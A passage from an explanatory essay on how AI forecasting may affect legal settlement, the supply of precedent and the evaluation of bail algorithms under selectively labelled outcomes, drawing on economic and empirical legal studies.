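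Two of Gans's assumptions fit this tool poorly. The user supplies the opponent's case as well as its own, so an opponent shown a simulation that favours the user has reason to doubt that the inputs were fair. An opponent who doesn't know about the simulation can infer nothing from the user's silence. Two parties could also run the same dispute with different documents and end up further from agreement than they began. The association does not report how often the simulator's users settle.

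### Why cheaper litigation could mean more trials

In *Hyperlaw* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that AI will make any given dispute more likely to go to trial. The change from the second row of the table to the third illustrates his reasoning. When litigation gets cheaper, the minimum the plaintiff will accept rises and the maximum the defendant will pay falls, so there may no longer be a payment that both would accept.

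Thompson is less certain about the number of disputes. He gives the example of Quincy, who is buying a used van from Genevieve. AI makes it cheaper for a lawyer to write a contract that covers the battery, the tires and many other things that could go wrong, so the two have less to disagree about. He calls this the contracting effect. But if suing also becomes cheap, Quincy has less reason to pay for a thorough contract or to settle a dispute, which is the litigation effect.

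The number of disputes therefore depends on whether AI cuts the cost of contracts or the cost of litigation by a larger percentage. Thompson expects the clearest increase in trials in tort law, which covers wrongs such as assault and defamation, because the people involved usually have no contract with each other. He says courts might respond by raising filing fees or tightening the rules on who may sue, which would restore some of the cost of litigation.

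Whether the parties still settle depends on how much AI saves them. Thompson cites research by Jonathan Choi and co-authors in which AI increased the speed of legal tasks by 12 to 32 percent, and a later study by Daniel Schwarcz and co-authors in which law students' productivity rose by as much as 130 percent. If the whole cost of a trial fell in proportion, a 32 percent gain would reduce the builder's and the client's costs from $100,000 to about $76,000 each, and they would still settle at beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5. A 130 percent gain would reduce the costs to about $43,000 each, and they would go to trial. The larger figure is probably too high for a complete trial, because AI speeds up drafting much more than it shortens a hearing or reduces an expert witness's fee.

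Thompson also assumes that the parties' beliefs stay the same. If AI cuts their costs but also gives them a good shared forecast, the forecast counteracts the effect of the lower costs. At costs of $40,000 each, the parties in the example would still settle if the forecast brought their estimates within 8 percentage points of each other.

Cheaper litigation can also create new disputes. A plaintiff with a 30 percent chance of winning $200,000 expects $60,000, which justifies a trial costing $40,000 but not one costing $100,000. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, predicts a litigation boom as AI lowers the barriers to pursuing claims. This effect occurs before any bargaining, and court records already provide some evidence on it.

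### Federal filings by people without lawyers

American courts call people who represent themselves *pro se* litigants. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The pro se share stayed near 11 percent from 2005 until 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8 percent in 2025. People filed 41,490 pro se cases in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. The number of cases in which the plaintiff had a lawyer did not fall by a similar amount.

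The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs, and from cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Cases such as patent and insurance disputes showed almost no increase. One would expect this pattern if chatbots had made complaints easier to write. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, whose documents are more common in the archive the researchers used.

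Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that AI cannot account for all of the rise, and that the study did not establish whether the new pro se plaintiffs would otherwise have hired lawyers or not sued at all. That distinction matters here because only people who would not otherwise have sued add to the number of disputes. The response treats the 1,600 complaints as the centre of the study, but the evidence for the rise comes from the much larger set of court records. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar increase among plaintiffs in about 2.8 million filings, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent, which persisted after adjustment for earlier trends.

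More filings have not brought a visible shift towards decisions on the merits. Shah and Levy compared how pro se cases ended when they ended within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Clear loss for the pro se party | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win for the pro se party | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The settlement model assumes that every case ends in settlement or trial, but most of these cases end in neither. Clear wins stayed under 1 percent even as the number of pro se cases ending within 180 days roughly doubled, to more than 4,000 a quarter. AI may be helping people to start cases without making them more likely to win. The 180-day limit excludes most of the cases that would go to trial, so the table cannot show whether Thompson's prediction is right.

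### Costs have moved more visibly than beliefs

So far, the evidence shows change mainly on the right side of the inequality, where costs are falling for plaintiffs who represent themselves in simple cases. That evidence is indirect, because it comes from filings rather than spending. Costs may not have fallen much for parties with lawyers. Shah and Levy found that the number of docket entries in the first 180 days of a represented case rose from 18.2 before AI to 22.5 in the second quarter of 2025. If lawyers use AI to file more documents instead of charging less, combined costs could stay high enough for most disputes to settle.

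Nobody has published comparable data showing that forecasts have narrowed the parties' disagreement. Attorneys have told Law360 that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, which would widen the disagreement, but their complaints are anecdotes. Researchers could get better evidence by following similar disputes with and without a shared forecast and recording both sides' estimates and the result.

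The additional filings are also a poor source of labels for a model that forecasts commercial disputes. They come mostly from people without lawyers, in types of case that are easy to start, and judges dismiss most of those that end early. A developer could collect thousands of these outcomes and still know little about how accurate its forecast would have been in a contested construction case that the parties settled after seeing it.

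## Courts: what happens to the law when fewer cases are decided

A verdict lets a forecaster check a prediction about one case. A court's decision can also become a *precedent*, a published decision that guides or binds later courts, which makes it useful to people outside the dispute. If forecasts lead more parties to settle, the public could lose some of this guidance along with the verdicts needed to test the forecasts.

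### Precedents as a capital stock

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treat the precedents in a field of law as capital, much like a factory's stock of machines. The stock yields information about which conduct the law penalizes and how heavily. It loses value as conditions change, and courts renew it with new decisions. If L is the stock, I is the number of new precedents in a year and δ (delta) is the yearly rate of depreciation, then

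L this year = I + (1 − δ) × L last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 precedents and loses 4 percent of its stock each year (δ = 0.04). Courts must add 40 a year to keep the stock constant. If they add only 20, the stock falls to 750 after about 17 years and eventually approaches 500.

In Landes and Posner's example, a decision about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons becomes less useful once people drive cars. New statutes can make precedents obsolete immediately. Broad rulings should last longer than narrow ones, so a general principle of liability should outlast a holding that railways must post flagmen at certain crossings.

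Most precedents are by-products of resolving disputes. The parties pay their lawyers and taxpayers pay the judge, but a litigant who wins an important ruling isn't paid when later courts rely on it. Most litigants don't expect to face the same question again, so they have little reason to care whether their case sets a precedent.

### How fast precedents lose value

Landes and Posner estimated depreciation from the citations in 658 federal appeals decisions of 1974 and 1975. They divided the number of citations to each earlier period's decisions by the number of opinions courts wrote in that period. Their estimate of the depreciation rate, δ, is the rate at which this ratio falls with age. Across all fields, it was 3.8 percent a year for Supreme Court precedents and 4.2 percent for those of other courts, so a precedent loses half its value in about 17 or 18 years. Most fields had rates between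 2 and 7 percent. The rate for other courts' civil rights precedents was 33 percent, but that figure comes from only 43 cases in a field that was changing quickly.

Black and Spriggs (2013) later studied all 6,299 decisions that the Supreme Court issued between its 1946 and 2004 terms. According to Lee Epstein's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, these precedents depreciated by about 80 percent between their first and twentieth years, and much of that loss came in the first few years. Depreciation barely depended on the ideological distance between the deciding court and the current one, or on whether a case concerned the Constitution or a statute.

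At a constant annual rate, an 80 percent loss over that period would be about 8 percent a year, well above the 3 percent that Landes and Posner found for the Supreme Court's citations to its own decisions. The methods differ, since Landes and Posner looked back from the citing decisions and Black and Spriggs followed each precedent forward. At either rate, a field without new decisions would lose much of its guidance within a generation.

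Citations also miss some uses of a precedent. Landes and Posner acknowledge that a ruling clear enough to prevent all disputes might never appear in a later opinion, although they think such rulings are rare. Forecasting software could make this problem more common. If thousands of parties settle based on forecasts that take a precedent into account, no court will cite the precedent in those cases, and it will appear to have depreciated.

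### Does ageing law correct itself?

Landes and Posner argue that a shortage of precedent tends to correct itself. As old decisions become less relevant, lawyers find it harder to predict what a court will do. The two sides' estimates diverge, and by the settlement inequality in the previous section, more disputes go to trial. Some of those trials produce new precedents, which reduce uncertainty and therefore litigation. The same thing happens after a new statute is passed, because its practical meaning is unclear until courts have applied it to a range of disputes.

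They tested part of this argument with 21 observations, each covering one field of law in either the Supreme Court or the appeals courts. Courts wrote more new opinions, relative to the existing stock of precedents, in fields where precedents depreciated faster. When the depreciation rate was 10 percent higher, the ratio of new opinions to existing precedents was about 7 percent higher.

Much of this relationship may be an artefact of the method, because Landes and Posner used the depreciation rate to calculate the stock. Suppose courts write 100 opinions a year in each of two fields for 20 years. With depreciation of 4 percent, the stock reaches about 1,400, and another 100 opinions equal 7.2 percent of it. With depreciation of 8 percent, the stock reaches about 1,010, and another 100 opinions equal 9.9 percent. The ratio of new opinions to stock is more than a third higher in the second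 field, even though the amount of litigation is the same. Landes and Posner's estimate implies a difference of about 60 percent, so the arithmetic alone could account for over half of it. They dismissed this objection because depreciation was almost uncorrelated with the size of the stock, but that is a weak check because some fields are far larger than others for unrelated reasons.

More litigation also doesn't guarantee better law. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) examines an older claim by Paul Rubin and George Priest that people litigate inefficient rules more often, so courts gradually replace them. In the paper's model, judges have biases and changing a precedent takes effort, so the judges who change one tend to be those who disagree with it most.

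Their example is a rule that makes every dog owner liable for bites. A better rule would excuse the owner of a golden retriever that someone had kicked, but a moderate judge may not think this improvement worth the effort. A judge who strongly favours dog owners might excuse the owners of all provoked dogs, including pit bulls, which could be worse than the original rule. The law reaches the efficient rule only in special circumstances. It still improves on average if judges add new considerations to old rules and can do so with fairly little effort, so fewer decisions would probably mean less improvement.

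### When both sides trust an outdated forecast

The self-correcting argument holds only if the parties notice that the law has become uncertain. A confident forecast based on old decisions could bring their estimates closer together even if those decisions are out of date.

Suppose builders used to win 70 percent of a type of $1 million claim, but judges' views have shifted and builders would now win only 40 percent. A trial costs each side $100,000. Builders' lawyers rely on the old decisions, while their opponents' lawyers have noticed the change. Their estimates of a claim's value differ by $300,000, more than the $200,000 the two sides would together save by settling, so they go to trial, and the new decisions begin to show the shift. If both sides instead trust a model trained on the old decisions, they settle for $700,000. Each defendant then pays $300,000 more than the claims are now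 worth on average, and there are no new decisions to show that the model is wrong.

A defendant who suspects the error has a good reason to go to trial, where they can expect to lose $400,000 and spend $100,000, which is $200,000 less than the settlement. If the case leads to an appeal and a published ruling, it can also help everyone else in the same position. A high court can change the rule for a whole class of disputes with a single decision, whereas one loan repayment provides very little evidence about a credit model. The law may therefore need far fewer decided cases than a statistical model does.

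A new ruling still requires someone to bring the right case. A homeowner with one dispute may prefer a safe settlement, while an insurer or government agency that expects to face the same question again has more to gain from a ruling. The parties also have more room to disagree if the tool gives a wider range when the relevant decisions are old. A forecast would therefore prevent its own correction only where it is outdated, gives a narrow range and is trusted by both sides. It is unclear how often all three conditions hold, and cheaper litigation could bring more of these cases to trial anyway.

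### The long fall in American trials

Trials were disappearing in the United States long before parties could consult a chatbot. Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease* (2025), brings together several measures of the decline:

- Trials made up 12 percent of the civil cases that federal courts disposed of in 1962 and about 1 percent by 2017.
- The share of tort cases that went to trial had fallen from about one in six to one in 46 by the early 2000s.
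- The number of juries selected fell from 10,338 in 1996 to 3,887 twenty years later, so the decline is not just a result of more filings.

Researchers have found similar declines in most American states that have data, in the United Kingdom and in Ontario. The historian Lawrence Friedman traces the American decline back to 1800.

Abramowicz, a law professor at George Washington University, emphasizes rising costs, which make settlement more attractive. Between 2001 and 2023, the price of legal services for American consumers rose 22 percent relative to the general price level. He accepts that this rise does not prove costs caused the decline, and the price index may miss improvements in the quality of legal work.

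Other explanations fit parts of the decline. In the United Kingdom, a fall in claims filed accounts for more of it. Some commentators blamed the growth of American plea bargaining on mandatory sentencing guidelines, but jury trials kept declining after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Arbitration and summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial, also replace some trials, although Abramowicz regards both partly as responses to cost.

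A decline in cases may also be benign, since Landes and Posner's model implies that a large stock of clear precedents should reduce litigation. Abramowicz points out that a shortage of lawsuits over broken contracts could mean either that the contracts are clear or that people can't afford to sue. The number of trials alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Courts can also hold fewer trials without producing fewer precedents. Landes and Posner think most precedent comes from published appeals decisions and that trials about disputed facts add little. Judges also interpret the law without a trial when they dismiss a claim or grant summary judgment, and the losing party can appeal. Landes and Posner's samples, which cover about one in ten appeals opinions with citations, imply roughly 2,200 such opinions in 1960 and 4,400 a year in 1974 and 1975. The number of these opinions therefore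 roughly doubled during a period that overlaps with the start of the long decline in trials.

Forecasters need trials to predict what juries will find, while lawyers mostly need appeals to learn what a statute means. A case that settles before any ruling provides neither, and even an appeal may not produce a precedent. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus 2020) describes how federal appeals courts with heavy caseloads ration their attention, so that only some cases receive a published opinion.

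### Private outcomes and unrepresentative public ones

Landes and Posner leave settlements out of their capital stock because even a public settlement reveals little about the content of legal rules. Arbitration involves a decision, but they describe it as a substitute for court that is cheaper partly because it produces no precedents. In a later article, *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), they argue that private judges have little incentive to create precedents because the parties pay to resolve their own dispute, while the benefits of a clear rule go largely to other people, including competitors.

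Arbitration awards are also usually confidential, so outsiders cannot use them as labels. The organization that runs the arbitration may be able to use them, as the American Arbitration Association did to train its AI Arbitrator.

Public decisions are also a poor sample of disputes. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Benjamin Klein argue that parties usually settle when the likely result is obvious, so the disputes that reach trial tend to be close. If both sides have equal stakes and estimate their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs should win about half of trials, even where the law strongly favours one side in most disputes.

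To see how this affects a forecaster, suppose plaintiffs would win 95 percent of disputes that clearly favour them, 50 percent of close ones and 5 percent of those that clearly favour the defendant. One in 50 clear disputes goes to trial, as does one in five close ones. The law then changes, and 200 disputes that used to favour plaintiffs now favour defendants.

| | All disputes, before | Trials, before | All disputes, after | Trials, after |
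|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favour plaintiff | 400 | 8 | 200 | 4 |
| Close | 200 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| Clearly favour defendant | 400 | 8 | 600 | 12 |
| Expected plaintiff win rate | 50% | 50% | 32% | 44% |

Plaintiffs' expected win rate across all disputes falls by 18 percentage points, but their win rate at trial falls by only 6. With just 56 trials, a forecaster could easily mistake that 6-point fall for chance.

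Trials can also make a good forecast look bad. A forecaster who knew the true odds in every dispute would pick the winner 86 percent of the time overall, but only 63 percent at trial. The bias runs the other way for the lender in the earlier example, who sees outcomes only for applicants the model classifies as safe.

### Claims that never reach a court

Predictions can also keep a case from being filed at all. Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, considers lawyers who use predictions to decide which clients to accept. If they accept only claims that resemble past winners, courts will hear fewer new arguments, and later tools will be trained on an even narrower set of decisions. She calls this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the law's outputs become its inputs.

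Her main example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa, for twins Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The relevant statute referred to a mother and a father, and California courts had not faced this situation before. The court drew analogies with earlier cases, including some about men and women who had no biological tie to a child, and required Elisa to pay.

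Alexander imagines Emily taking this claim to a lawyer who uses a prediction tool. The tool's data contains no similar victory, so it would probably give the claim a low score, and the lawyer might turn her away. If that happened, the data would still contain no such victory when the developer next retrained the tool. This is the selective-labels problem again, except that the lawyer's decision about whom to represent determines which outcomes exist.

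Alexander doubted that software could make the analogies the court made. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so that doubt now carries less weight. Her broader argument doesn't depend on it, because she also considers tools that reproduce past patterns perfectly. A tool could correctly estimate that a new claim has a 10 percent chance of success, and a lawyer paid only for winning could sensibly decline it. If every lawyer did the same, courts would never hear such claims, including the one in ten that would have changed the law.

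Some evidence suggests that lawyers already behave this way without software. In research from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two co-authors found that employment lawyers were moving from discrimination claims to wage claims, which are easier to prove. Even people with sound discrimination claims had trouble finding a lawyer. The research shows that pessimistic predictions can keep good claims out of court, but it doesn't show that software makes the problem worse.

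Software could also have the opposite effect. Alexander suggests that lawyers might use income from safer cases to pay for riskier ones, or discover types of claim that others have neglected. One Florida injury lawyer built a large practice after learning by accident that his clients had unpaid wage claims, which he might have found sooner with a good tool. Alexander therefore calls the effect on unusual claims "an open empirical question". To answer it, researchers could compare the clients whom similar firms accept before and after adopting a tool, especially clients whose claims have no close precedent.

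### Publishing decisions and paying for new ones

The easiest remedy is to publish more existing decisions. Arbitration providers could release awards with the parties' names removed, which would give outsiders outcomes to test predictions against without new hearings. These awards would add little precedent because courts do not have to follow them. Publication could also reduce the privacy that leads some parties to choose arbitration.

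Better access to court records avoids the privacy problem, since most of these records are already public in principle. Alexander cites a study that used several legal research products to count one Texas judge's summary judgment opinions in patent cases. The counts ranged from nine to 32. A developer who trains on one of these databases could be missing most of the relevant labels, even though the judge produced them.

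Other remedies pay for new decisions. Landes and Posner discuss giving litigants a royalty each time someone cites their case, as songwriters receive when a radio station plays their song. They also consider subsidizing court cases or taxing private arbitration. They favour a general subsidy over one for important cases alone because it is hard to predict which cases will matter. But a general subsidy would also pay for many routine disputes, and the recent rise in federal filings by people without lawyers has brought few clear wins and many dismissals. A fund for test cases could concentrate on questions where the precedents are old or contradictory, though its clients might still accept a good settlement offer before the court rules.

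Government lawyers can pursue cases that private lawyers find unprofitable. Alexander proposes that agencies study how private lawyers use prediction tools in the fields each agency regulates, then bring the kinds of cases those lawyers don't. Her main example supports this idea better than she indicates, because the El Dorado County district attorney brought the original child support case against Elisa B. But governments have political priorities and are unlikely to fund claims against themselves.

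Alexander also suggests training tools more heavily on unusual claims that succeeded. This might persuade lawyers to accept more unusual claims, but it would make the predicted probabilities less accurate. A firm could instead leave the forecasts unskewed and reserve some of its time for claims with a low predicted chance of success.

### Sending a random share of disputes to court

Test cases can renew the law, but they measure a forecast's accuracy poorly because people choose them for being unusual. A fair test needs an *audit sample*, a set of cases selected at random, with known probability, and fully checked regardless of what the model predicts.

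*Predictive Decisionmaking* (Abramowicz 2006) describes an arbitration scheme in which a computer would send one in ten cases to an ordinary court. If the court disagreed with the arbitrator, the arbitrator would pay the government ten times the fee for the case. If it agreed, the arbitrator would receive a payment on the same scale. With a fee of $5,000, a disagreement would cost the arbitrator $50,000. Because arbitrators wouldn't know which cases the computer would choose, they would have a reason to decide every case as they expected a court to decide it.

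He presents this as a possibility, not a recommendation. Trying a tenth of the cases would be expensive, and only large firms could bear the risk of the penalties. The scheme would also achieve little if arbitrators already decide as judges would. Testing a model doesn't require the penalties, because the court's decisions would be useful labels on their own, especially if the judge had not seen the arbitrator's award or the software's forecast.

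*Trial by Market* (Abramowicz 2005) takes the idea further in a thought experiment where traders' bets determine the results of cases and courts hear a random few to give traders a reason to predict accurately. *Prediction Markets and Law* argues that enthusiasm for such markets in law is misplaced. More recently, *The Predictive Path of Justice* (Ast) proposes restricting trading to accredited legal professionals under confidentiality agreements. It would also let experts train AI agents to trade for them, so that small disputes have enough traders. Courts would still need to hear random cases, because without decided cases the agents could only bet on one another's forecasts.

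None of these schemes would work easily for disputes that the parties have already settled. People settle to avoid a trial, so forcing some of them into one would discourage settlement. A more practical option would be to ask a random sample of settling parties to let retired judges review their documents and issue non-binding decisions. Some parties would refuse, and their disputes might differ from the rest. The judges would also hear no live witnesses, so their decisions would be careful human assessments rather than verdicts. These assessments could show whether a forecast was badly wrong about settled cases, but they would not create precedent.

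## Bail: estimating unseen outcomes from judges who differ

When police arrest someone in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release or detain them until trial. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit another crime. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have done either. But courts make many bail decisions and often spread similar defendants across several judges. One judge releases some defendants whom another would detain, and researchers use these disagreements to estimate the missing outcomes.

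### Why a simple comparison fails

To compare an algorithm with a judge, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would release had been released. The researcher can't reliably infer this from released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record if the judge noticed something that the data omit.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the data. The judge releases the 60 whose relatives came to the hearing, and 6 of them fail. Of the 40 the judge detains, 16 would have failed if released. A researcher who doesn't know about the relatives sees a failure rate of 10 percent and concludes that releasing all 100 would lead to 10 failures, when it would lead to 22. An algorithm that recommends releasing everyone would look much better than it is.

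*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives a gang tattoo as an example of information that a judge has and an algorithm lacks. It also notes that judges react to cues that predict little, such as demeanour. If the judge in the example had reacted to cues like that, the 40 detained people would have been no riskier than the rest, and the shortcut would have given the right answer. The researcher's data would look the same whether the judge had reacted to those cues or to real signs of risk.

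Judges may also have aims besides preventing failures, which economists call the *omitted payoff* problem. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender as punishment may have predicted the risk correctly. The problem is smaller for bail in New York, where state law ties the decision to whether the defendant will return to court. However, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) points out that the same law lists factors with no proven link to court attendance.

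### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called *contraction*, which avoids guessing the missing outcomes. It takes the decisions of a lenient judge and uses the algorithm to make them stricter:

1. The lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 90 fail.
2. The algorithm ranks those 900 by predicted risk and detains the riskiest 200, leaving 700.
3. The researcher counts the failures among the 700. The judge really did release these people, so the court has their outcomes, and 40 failed.
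4. The researcher finds a stricter judge with a similar caseload who also released 700 of 1,000 people. Of these, 60 failed.

With the same number of people released, the algorithm's choices lead to a third fewer failures. Detaining 200 more people prevents 50 failures if the algorithm chooses them, but only 30 if the stricter judge does. The stricter judge may have used information the algorithm lacked, but the comparison allows for this because it counts real outcomes for both.

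The method assumes that the court assigns cases as if at random. If the stricter judge works a shift with more serious arrests, the 60 failures may reflect the caseload. The method also needs a judge at least as lenient as the algorithm. If no judge releases more than 900 of 1,000 people, contraction cannot test an algorithm that would release 950.

Comparing a single pair of judges also gives weak evidence, because even if the algorithm and the stricter judge were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 20 or more failures in about one in 25 comparisons.

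Another limitation is that the 40 failures depend on both the algorithm and the lenient judge, who had already detained 100 people. Suppose the algorithm on its own would have released 30 of those 100, and 30 fewer of the others. If all 30 of the detainees it released failed, its total could be as high as 70 failures, which is worse than the stricter judge's 60.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to evaluate an algorithm on New York City bail records. The algorithm combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Because the court assigned cases to judges at random, the researchers could observe what happened to some people whom lenient judges released but stricter judges would have detained. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained,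 the researchers tried several assumptions about how much it mattered that the judges had information the records lacked.

In simulations, the algorithm could reduce failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9 percent without more failures. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities.

The study also suggests that judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. When stricter judges detained more people, they drew the additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than starting with the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it was more consistent.

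One criticism is that judges might reasonably care about things other than failures, such as whether detention makes someone lose a job. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results when they accounted for defendants' employment and marital status. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges value. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and found that an algorithm would improve on their decisions where they made those mistakes. Whether the algorithm should make every decision depended on how much weight one gives to detention and to failures. His reanalysis therefore supports the original study's conclusions about judges' mistakes more strongly than it supports full automation.

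Release can also mean different things. A New York judge can release someone on a promise to return, order supervision, or set bail that the person manages to pay. If lenient judges order more supervision, their defendants may fail less often because of it, and the outcomes would not show how often they would have failed if released on a promise alone.

The assumptions behind comparisons of judges can also fail for some types of case. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) tested them on Philadelphia bail records from another researcher's study of how detention affects convictions. The test rejected the assumptions for three of four types of offence, but not for all cases together, which shows why researchers should check each type separately. The result doesn't refute the New York study, because some of the assumptions matter only for estimating the effect on convictions.

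### Different assumptions, different estimates

The records of the lenient and the stricter judge can also help estimate how many of the 1,000 defendants would fail if the court released them all. The lenient judge's records already include 90 failures, so the unknown is how many of the 100 people that judge detained would also fail.

One approach treats the assigned judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. With two judges, the estimated failure rate is the difference in recorded failures per case divided by the difference in release rates:

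(0.09 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.15

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general formula for any number of judges. Among defendants with the same recorded features, it is

Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

Here D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant, Y is 1 if the defendant fails, Z identifies the judge, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The formula gives the failure rate for everyone only if the lenient judge's extra willingness to release people is unrelated to their unrecorded risk. In the example, it implies 150 failures, including 60 among the 100 people the lenient judge detains. If the 200 people whom only the stricter judge would detain are riskier than average, 150 is too high. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong and also derive ranges that do not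 need it.

Another method extends the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The failure rate among released defendants rises from 8.6 percent for the stricter judge to 10 percent for the lenient one. A straight line through those points reaches 10.7 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between New York judges to estimate the average risk of Black and white defendants, including those the judges detained. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates was due to the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

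Researchers can also use agreement among experts to fill in missing labels, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes. If nearly every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the method labels those defendants as failures. A model can then learn about dangers that experts recognize and that data on released people don't show. But experts can share a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which the less accurate judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicted misconduct poorly. If every judge detained these people, the method would label them all as failures.

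| Method | Assumption | Estimated failures among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variable | The lenient judge's extra releases are unrelated to unrecorded risk | 150 |
| Trend across judges | The failure rate keeps rising in a straight line | 107 |
| Expert agreement | All 100 people the lenient judge detained would fail | 190 |
| Bounds | None about those 100 people | 90 to 190 |

The range in the last row doesn't depend on choosing an assumption, and it is sometimes enough for a decision. In the contraction example, suppose the algorithm on its own would release only 15 of the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. Whatever those 15 people did, the algorithm's total would be at most 55 failures, fewer than the stricter judge's 60.

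In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) apply similar reasoning to the choice between algorithms. They study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of algorithms that no alternative can beat on one measure without doing worse on another. The measures are the error rate for each of two groups and the gap in how the algorithm treats the groups. For one common way of measuring these, they provide a test of whether any pattern of missing outcomes could place the current algorithm on the frontier. If none could, they construct a replacement that, under every possible pattern, is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

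Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier exactly only if there is overlap and outcomes are *missing at random*. Missing at random means that, among people with the same recorded features, those whose outcomes are missing are, on average, as risky as the others. This assumption fails if judges detain people because of unrecorded warning signs. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real data, so it is unclear how often the ranges will be narrow enough to settle a choice.

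### If every judge followed the same model

Most of these methods depend on judges who disagree. Suppose every judge follows the same model and cutoff, so that each releases the same kinds of people, 700 out of 1,000, and 40 of those 700 fail. Contraction then has no lenient judge to start from, the instrumental-variable formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the trend has only one point. The agreement method labels all 300 detained people as failures, which treats the model's recommendations as proof that the model was right. Bounds can still be computed, but they widen to between 40 and 340 failures.

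Even partial deference to the model makes the estimate less precise. If the difference in release rates between two judges shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4, the random error in the instrumental-variable estimate becomes about five times as large. Researchers would need about 25 times as many cases to get the same precision.

Judges could also follow the same model but choose different cutoffs. The more lenient judges would still release some defendants whom the stricter ones would detain, revealing those defendants' outcomes. But all the judges would rank defendants in the same order, so contraction would compare the model with itself.

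### How far judges follow risk scores

At present, American judges often depart from risk scores. Goh and colleagues examined 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release on a promise to return, without bail or supervision, for 88 percent of defendants. Judges were much less likely to follow that recommendation when the charge was serious:

| Charge | Tool recommended release on a promise | Judges followed that recommendation |
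|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx made the recommended decision 72 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. The study couldn't establish whether judges looked at the recommendation, so even the high figure for misdemeanours may mean that judges agreed with the recommendation rather than deferred to it.

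A randomized trial gives better evidence of whether a risk score influences judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that combines nine factors. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review. But in a sample of 1,891, the rates of false alarms and missed risks did not differ significantly from those in the comparison group. Judges would probably have made many of the same decisions without the score.

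The review finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool introduced in 2003 declined over time. But the tools are mostly simple statistical scores, and judges might respond differently to a system that can discuss the details of a case.

Some of this resistance may be justified. In a separate analysis of the Public Safety Assessment, Eli Ben-Michael and co-authors found that its recommendations alone produced more false positives than judges did without it. A study of 62 judges found that some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made better use of details such as aggravating circumstances. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would prevent some poor decisions, but it would also discard the information those judges use.

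Goh and colleagues want New York judges to follow the tool's recommendations more closely, and they recommend training judges in the evidence behind it. They report that, among released defendants whom the tool had recommended for release on a promise to return, 90 percent attended every court date. That is reassuring about the people judges released, but it doesn't show how the people they detained would have behaved. Judges may have been right to detain some of them because of facts the tool lacks.

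Relying on disagreement between judges for data is unfair, because a defendant's freedom can depend on who hears the case. If judges followed the tool more closely, that could reduce this unfairness, as well as the racial gap that Goh and colleagues found in how often judges followed it. A city where judges did so would need another source of outcomes, such as releasing a small random share of the defendants whom the tool would narrowly advise against releasing.

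## Lending and payment fraud: learning about the people who are refused

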